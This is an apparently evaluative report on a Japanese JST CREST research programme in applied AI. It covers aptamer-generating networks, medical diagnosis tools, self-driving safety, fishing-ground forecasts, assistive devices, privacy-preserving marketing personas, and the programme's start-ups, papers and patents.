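Hamada's team used neural networks to propose aptamers, which are short strands of RNA or DNA that fold into shapes that bind to particular targets, such as a protein on a virus. Researchers usually find aptamers by mixing a huge pool of random strands with the target, keeping those that stick, copying them and repeating the process. This can only find strands that were in the pool or arose during copying.

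The team first built RaptRanker, which groups the surviving strands by sequence and structure and picks out promising ones. RaptGen, which the team published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2022, generates new sequences. It is also an autoencoder, but a variational one. It compresses each strand to a point on a simple map and can turn any point into a strand, so a researcher can pick a point near several good binders and get an untested sequence. In its final material, JST calls this the first time AI had generated aptamers.

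RfamGen, which the team was due to announce with Kyoto University in January 2024, designs new members of known RNA families. These molecules work only if they fold correctly, and folding depends on pairs of bases that may be far apart in the sequence. Changing one base of a pair usually requires changing the other to match. RfamGen therefore uses the family's shared structure as well as its sequences.

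Ribomic, a pharmaceutical company on the team, was already using a prototype of the design system in 2021. Etoh also reported new aptamers against the dengue virus and the virus that causes COVID-19, but gave no figures for how many generated sequences worked in the laboratory. The evidence so far supports a new research tool. Etoh noted that developing a drug takes about ten years, so it will be years before anyone knows whether the tool leads to a medicine.

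### The missing language models

When the area opened in 2016, convolutional networks, which are especially good at images, dominated deep learning. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind large language models, in June 2017, which helps explain why the first teams did not plan for it. But even the last call for proposals, in 2018, brought in no general-purpose speech or language project. The applied teams did some language work. Taishiro Kishimoto's team, for example, analysed transcripts of psychiatric interviews for signs of illness.

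Work on reasoning was even scarcer. Tokuyasu Kakuta's legal drafting project came nearest. It organised a large database of local-government ordinances, derived templates from them and built a prototype that helped officials write new ones. This work is closer to finding and adapting suitable text than to working out what a law implies. Kakuta's team was the only one of the 18 with a single research group.

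In JST's interim material of February 2021, Etoh wrote that the quality of machine translation before and after 2018 was completely different, and that transformers were about to do the same for video and speech. His slides for the interim evaluation listed the rapid ageing of techniques as an unsolved problem for the area, with transformers and giant language models as examples.

Shinoda's team, whose purpose was to make deep learning faster, concentrated on convolutional networks and did not explicitly test transformers on Fugaku until 2022. Its main method, K-FAC, was not the obstacle, as other researchers had already applied it to transformers, which Osawa and colleagues themselves noted in 2020.

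Before the final evaluation, Etoh and his advisers discussed how the area should have responded to generative AI, and JST's final material records two views. The first is that AI is a catalyst, and that a team working on a fixed social problem can stay on course while techniques change, as Etoh had argued earlier. The final evaluators also praised this approach. The second is that AI is the foundation of the next generation of technology, and that the area should have had a plan for changing direction when generative AI took over the field.

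The first view fits most of the teams. A bank still needs to detect fraud whatever network it uses, and a language model would be no help on a chip that runs on a few tens of milliwatts. The view does not fit Shinoda's team, which aimed to make a technology faster rather than solve a fixed social problem. When people wanted to train different networks, that team's problem changed. After the stage gate, however, Etoh had no scheduled point at which to ask whether the team was still speeding up the right thing.

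Etoh leaned towards the second view. He regretted that the area had focused so much on its end uses that it failed to keep up with the technology. He wrote that ideally he would have kept the social goals and quickly chosen new base technologies as they improved. But he doubted that any programme with a fixed five-year term and a fixed strategic objective could follow a change as large as the arrival of language models. He thought that if Japan wanted to build up AI as a foundational technology, it would need a larger organisation run from the top down.

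## What did the applied projects deliver, and what is in use?

Ryuji Hamamoto's endoscopy software has progressed furthest of all the applied work, although his team left the programme at the stage gate. Doctors in Japan can use the software on patients, and a more advanced version followed in 2025. Most of the other teams finished with prototypes, trials or small services, and for several, the latest evidence of use dates from between 2022 and January 2024.

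### Medicine

Colorectal cancer usually grows from polyps, which a doctor can remove during a colonoscopy. Doctors miss about 24% of polyps, according to the electronics company NEC (2021). From 2016, NEC and the National Cancer Center trained software on images of more than 10,000 lesions, along with specialists' findings, and reused techniques from NEC's face recognition. According to slides by the center's endoscopist Yamada (2021), the software checks 30 video frames a second and circles anything suspicious within about 0.3 seconds. Japan approved it on 30 November 2020, and NEC released it there in January 2021 as WISE VISION Endoscopy.

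The first version of NEC's WISE VISION software only points out possible lesions, while a newer one, A1000, also helps doctors tell different kinds apart. Japan approved A1000 in March 2025 in a stricter class of medical device, according to Hamamoto (2026). It is still unclear how much patients benefit. National Cancer Center Japan (2024) describes a 1,400-participant trial of AI-assisted colonoscopy that started in December 2023 and is due to end on 31 December 2026. One outcome is the number of precancerous polyps that doctors find per examination. Doctors in Japan use WISE VISION and two rival products in the trial, so the results will be more informative about AI assistance in general than about NEC's software.

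Ken'ichi Morooka's team worked on cervical screening. A slide holds tens of thousands of cells, and a specialist must not miss even one abnormal one. Existing American systems photograph the slide at a single focal depth, and in these flat images mild precancerous cells look much like normal ones. Morooka's team photographed the same cells at several depths and used the differences between the images to recover the cells' shape. By February 2021 the team had 1,062 specimens and 24,369 cell images.

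Morooka (諸岡) reported in *3D 画像認識 AI による革新的癌診断支援システムの構築* that the cancer diagnosis support system distinguished normal cells from mildly precancerous ones with 87% to 94% accuracy, compared with about 60% for older systems. These figures are for single cells, and a screening laboratory would also need results for whole slides. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of normal cells, a slide with 20,000 normal cells would produce 1,000 false alarms.

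The team had hoped to finish a product within the project. JST's evaluators thought this goal might have been too ambitious, and the system still needed approval as a medical device in Japan. In March 2024 Morooka's new university, Kumamoto University (熊本大学), gave Japanese medical institutions free, temporary access to a cloud version for non-profit research and evaluation only. The university reported in *3D 画像認識 AI による細胞診支援システムの公開* (2024) that the system had missed no cancers or precancers on slides from the team's own database, but a test on slides from other hospitals would be more convincing.

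Morooka's focus on depth looks sound, because another group has since taken the idea further. In February 2026, the company CYBO and the Cancer Institute Hospital in Tokyo announced a system that makes detailed 3D images of up to a million cells on a slide. They call it the world's first clinical-grade autonomous cell-screening system.

Toshihisa Tanaka's team wanted to help doctors diagnose epilepsy from brain waves. Many patients have brief abnormal discharges, called spikes, between seizures, but there are too few specialists to read all the recordings. The team built a secure cloud database and software for labelling the data. In March 2022 the database held 1,773 cases from eight hospitals and universities, according to Tanaka's final report, although JST's evaluators counted seven sites.

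One of the team's detectors, Satelight, uses self-attention, the core mechanism of the transformer. The team trained it on recordings from 50 children, in which five experts had marked 16,008 spikes and 15,478 artefacts (signals that can look like spikes but do not come from epilepsy). Satelight was 87.6% accurate, with a false-detection rate of 13.3%. Spikes and artefacts were about equally common in this dataset. In a recording with few spikes, a larger share of the detections would be false.

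Tanaka's team founded Sigron in September 2022 to offer remote diagnosis, in which specialists read brain waves with help from AI. Hospitals get a useful service immediately, and the specialists' work produces labels for training better software. JST reported that by January 2024 the team had finished the cloud system and was still working towards regulatory approval. The team had also begun early work on fine-tuning a large language model to write patient records. The evaluators' main criticisms were that the team lacked patents and had not fully analysed a set of recordings from inside the skull.

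Shin'ichi Satoh and the psychiatrist Taishiro Kishimoto wanted to build a "barometer of the mind" because psychiatrists have few objective measures of how ill someone is. Their team collected about 1,000 psychiatric interviews and 17 million characters of patients' social media text, according to JST. They then used software to detect signs of illness in how people spoke and wrote.

In its report for fiscal 2020, the team gave accuracies of about 85% for depression, over 90% for dementia, 75% for anxiety and 70% for schizophrenia. September 2020 slides published by JST contain somewhat lower results from interview transcripts: 79% for telling people with depression from healthy people, and 89% for dementia. The team trained the software on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest, rotating which third was used for testing.

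Even 85% would be too low for screening the general public. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 had depression, and the software were right about 85% of the ill and 85% of the healthy, it would find about 43 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 143 others. Repeat interviews are another risk. By March 2022 the team had 445 participants, many of whom must have been interviewed more than once. If the same person's interviews are used in both training and testing, the software may partly recognise the speaker instead of the illness.

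Besides developing software to detect distress in posts, the team used a food-diary app to estimate stress and studied the public mood during the pandemic. The final evaluators' worry about the attention economy concerned the team's hashtag software, which was meant to make posts more popular. A 2019 version imitated how popular users choose their tags, which made it 1.2 times as effective.

A follow-on JST grant has paid for the psychiatric work since then. By March 2024 the researchers had 1,279 recordings, totaling about 1,200 hours. They were trying to estimate how severe an illness is so that doctors could intervene. According to JST, the work was still a research project.

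### Self-driving vehicles

Shinpei Kato's team assumed that a self-driving vehicle does more good by stopping in time than by getting through every complicated situation. The team addressed road dangers, such as someone stepping out from a blind spot, and system faults, such as an algorithm that fails or finishes too late.

The team represented the driving software as a graph of steps, each passing its result to the next. Object detection, for example, has to finish before the software can plan a safe path. If a step takes too long, the system can detect the delay and stop the vehicle before acting on old information. The team also examined the inner layers of the object-detection network to find out what each detection was based on and when it was likely to be wrong. In 2019 this cut false detections by up to 10.24%, according to JST.

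Kato's final report gives an accuracy of close to 100% for predicting dangers and faults, but only within the operational design domain, the conditions the system was designed for. A slow bus on a fixed route encounters far fewer unexpected situations than a car in city traffic. JST's evaluators wrote that prediction was the project's main subject, but that the result on predicting danger amounted to little more than a new timing parameter in the graph.

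They gave more credit for practical use. Yamaha Motor used the system in factory carts, and Toyota used it in self-driving buses at the Tokyo Olympic athletes' village. In August 2021 one of the buses hit a visually impaired Paralympic athlete there, and Toyota suspended the service for several days. The buses carried human operators, so the accident does not by itself point to a fault in Kato's software.

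Working with an insurer, the team also designed an insurance policy for self-driving vehicles and obtained official authorisation for it. Nobody can guarantee perfectly safe driving, so the team aimed for a system that an insurer would cover. The evaluators of the small phase praised this approach but found parts of the research only modestly original.

Kato's team released some of its work through Autoware, open-source self-driving software that began at Nagoya University. The team also released Automan, a web service for storing and labelling driving data. TIER IV, a company that Kato co-founded, put the results into practice. Because Autoware and TIER IV already existed when the grant began, it is hard to say how much the 318 million yen from CREST contributed to their later success.

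### Fishing

Masaaki Iiyama's team wanted fishers to earn more without catching more. Fuel makes up 17% of a small coastal fishing business's costs, according to the slides *FishTechによるサステイナブル漁業モデルの構築* (飯山, 2019), so knowing where the fish are can save money.

The team first needed good estimates of sea conditions. Satellites measure surface temperature, but clouds leave gaps in the data. A neural network filled these gaps in seconds, with a typical error below 1°C. Iiyama's colleagues also built a 2 km-resolution forecasting model of the seas around Japan, and finer models for parts of the coast, down to 100 m for Lake Hamana.

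A second network predicted where to find skipjack tuna up to three days ahead by comparing present temperature patterns with those of past good fishing grounds and ruling out unsuitable waters. Iiyama reported in *FishTech によるサステイナブル漁業モデルの創出* that it beat the average fisher's catch, and that in 2021 the forecasts sent to working fishers were much more accurate than those of an older model. The team spent another year improving its models for the open sea and the coast, but in December 2022 JST's evaluators still found the accuracy results for its fishing-ground maps insufficient.

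In the small phase, the team calculated that its forecasting method could in theory raise the squid catch in the central North Pacific by 38%. It also estimated that making krill fishing 30% more efficient would lower prices but still raise the value of the catch by 20%. Fishers would then have a reason to catch more, so the work serves conservation only where someone enforces catch limits.

Iiyama's team founded Ocean Eyes in April 2019 to sell sea information through a service called Gyojo Navi ("fishing-ground navigator"). User accounts rose from 60 in May 2021 to 180 in March 2022, just short of the target of 200. The company was also testing the service with offshore purse-seine boats.

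### Disability and marketing

Yoichi Ochiai's team developed devices with the people who would use them. Ontenna, by team member Tatsuya Honda of Fujitsu, turns sound into vibration and light so that deaf people can feel it. In December 2020 Fujitsu released free teaching materials that let children at schools for the deaf program how the device reacts to sounds.

See-Through Captions displays live subtitles on a transparent screen, so a deaf person can read what someone is saying and still see their face. The development team included a deaf member and tried the system at Tsukuba City Hall, among other places. It won the Japanese round of the James Dyson Award in 2021. In January 2024 Etoh wrote that it was being commercialised, while the final evaluators wrote that it was already a product.

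A third project built powered prosthetic legs for Hirotada Ototake, a writer born without arms and legs, who wanted to walk 100 metres on the track of Japan's National Stadium. The final evaluators praised the project for giving people with missing limbs a new option. The evidence for Ochiai's work is mostly awards, demonstrations and media coverage. Etoh did not report how many people use the devices or how much they benefit.

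Takahiro Hara's team worked on a common problem in online marketing, that shops know nothing about new customers. Another company might have data on them, but to share it the two would normally have to match customer identities, which raises privacy problems. The team had each service turn its customers' behaviour into "personas", or typical customer profiles, and share only those.

In one test, the team used web advertising data to recommend new products to new customers of an online shop. According to JST, accuracy was dozens of times higher than with earlier methods. The shop's own records were of little use for these customers, so the earlier methods may have had low accuracy, which makes a large multiple easier to reach. For example, going from 1 to 30 correct recommendations per 1,000 would be a 30-fold improvement, but 97% of the recommendations would still be wrong.

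The team also worked on finding customers for a product. Many recommendation systems describe each customer and each product by a list of numbers, then multiply the matching numbers and add the results to get a score. Shops usually look for the products with the highest scores for one customer. Hara and his colleague Daichi Amagata defined the reverse search, which finds the customers most interested in one product, and made it hundreds of times faster than existing techniques.

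In October 2021, KDDI Research, Osaka University and Nagoya University set up a council of organisations to test the personas in practice. By January 2024, the team had applied for five patents and launched a start-up to model how people behave in physical places. Sharing personas is safer than sharing customer lists, but a persona that fits only a few people could still reveal a lot about them.

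Three of the projects that ended at the gate had also built sensors or data systems:

- Takenao Ohkawa's team combined its cattle-tracking tags with blood and saliva samples to study stress.
- Katsufumi Sato's team used devices on seabirds and turtles to measure wind and waves as well as water temperature.
- Yuji Sekiya's team built Hayabusa, a platform for storing and analysing data on cyberattacks in real time.

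### The companies

The final evaluators wrote that the area had led to many start-ups. Not all the companies in JST's reports owe their existence to it.

| Organisation | Team | Founded | Connection with CREST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZenmuTech | Hanaoka | 2014 | Existing company that worked with the team |
| TIER IV | Kato | December 2015 | Founded a year before the team's funding began |
| Synesthesias | Kato | September 2016 | Founded three months before the funding began |
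| xDiversity | Ochiai | November 2018 | Non-profit association founded by the team |
| Ocean Eyes | Iiyama | April 2019 | Founded by team members to use the results |
| Tokyo Artisan Intelligence | Shinoda | March 2020 | Founded by a team member, partly to use the results |
| Sigron | Tanaka | September 2022 | Founded to use the results |

JST's final evaluators included ZenmuTech among the new start-ups, but Etoh left it out of his lists. He included Synesthesias, which planned to turn data from self-driving vehicles into virtual-reality experiences. He also listed ZATTI Tech, a mapping company founded by students on Kato's team, but gave no founding date for it. Ocean Eyes, Tokyo Artisan Intelligence and Sigron are the companies that most clearly grew out of the funded research. Etoh gave no revenue figures for any of them.

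### Papers, patents and software

For the accelerated phase, the final evaluators counted 600 refereed papers, 12 patent applications, 15 press releases and 11 public software packages or databases. The 600 papers show that the teams kept up their academic work. They cannot be added to the 545 papers Etoh had reported by November 2020, because the first teams were already in their accelerated phase by then, so the two periods overlap.

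The patent figures are harder to interpret because the two interim counts differ. Etoh reported 29 applications (22 domestic and seven international) in his interim material, while JST's interim evaluators counted ten, from five teams. Neither explained the difference. In the accelerated phase, when the teams had twice as much money, they applied for far fewer patents than before by Etoh's count, but slightly more by the evaluators'.

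None of these totals measures use, because a company can apply for a patent it never uses, and a database can be public without anyone else working with it. Iiyama's sea forecasts have only 180 accounts, but those accounts better indicate whether people wanted the forecasts.
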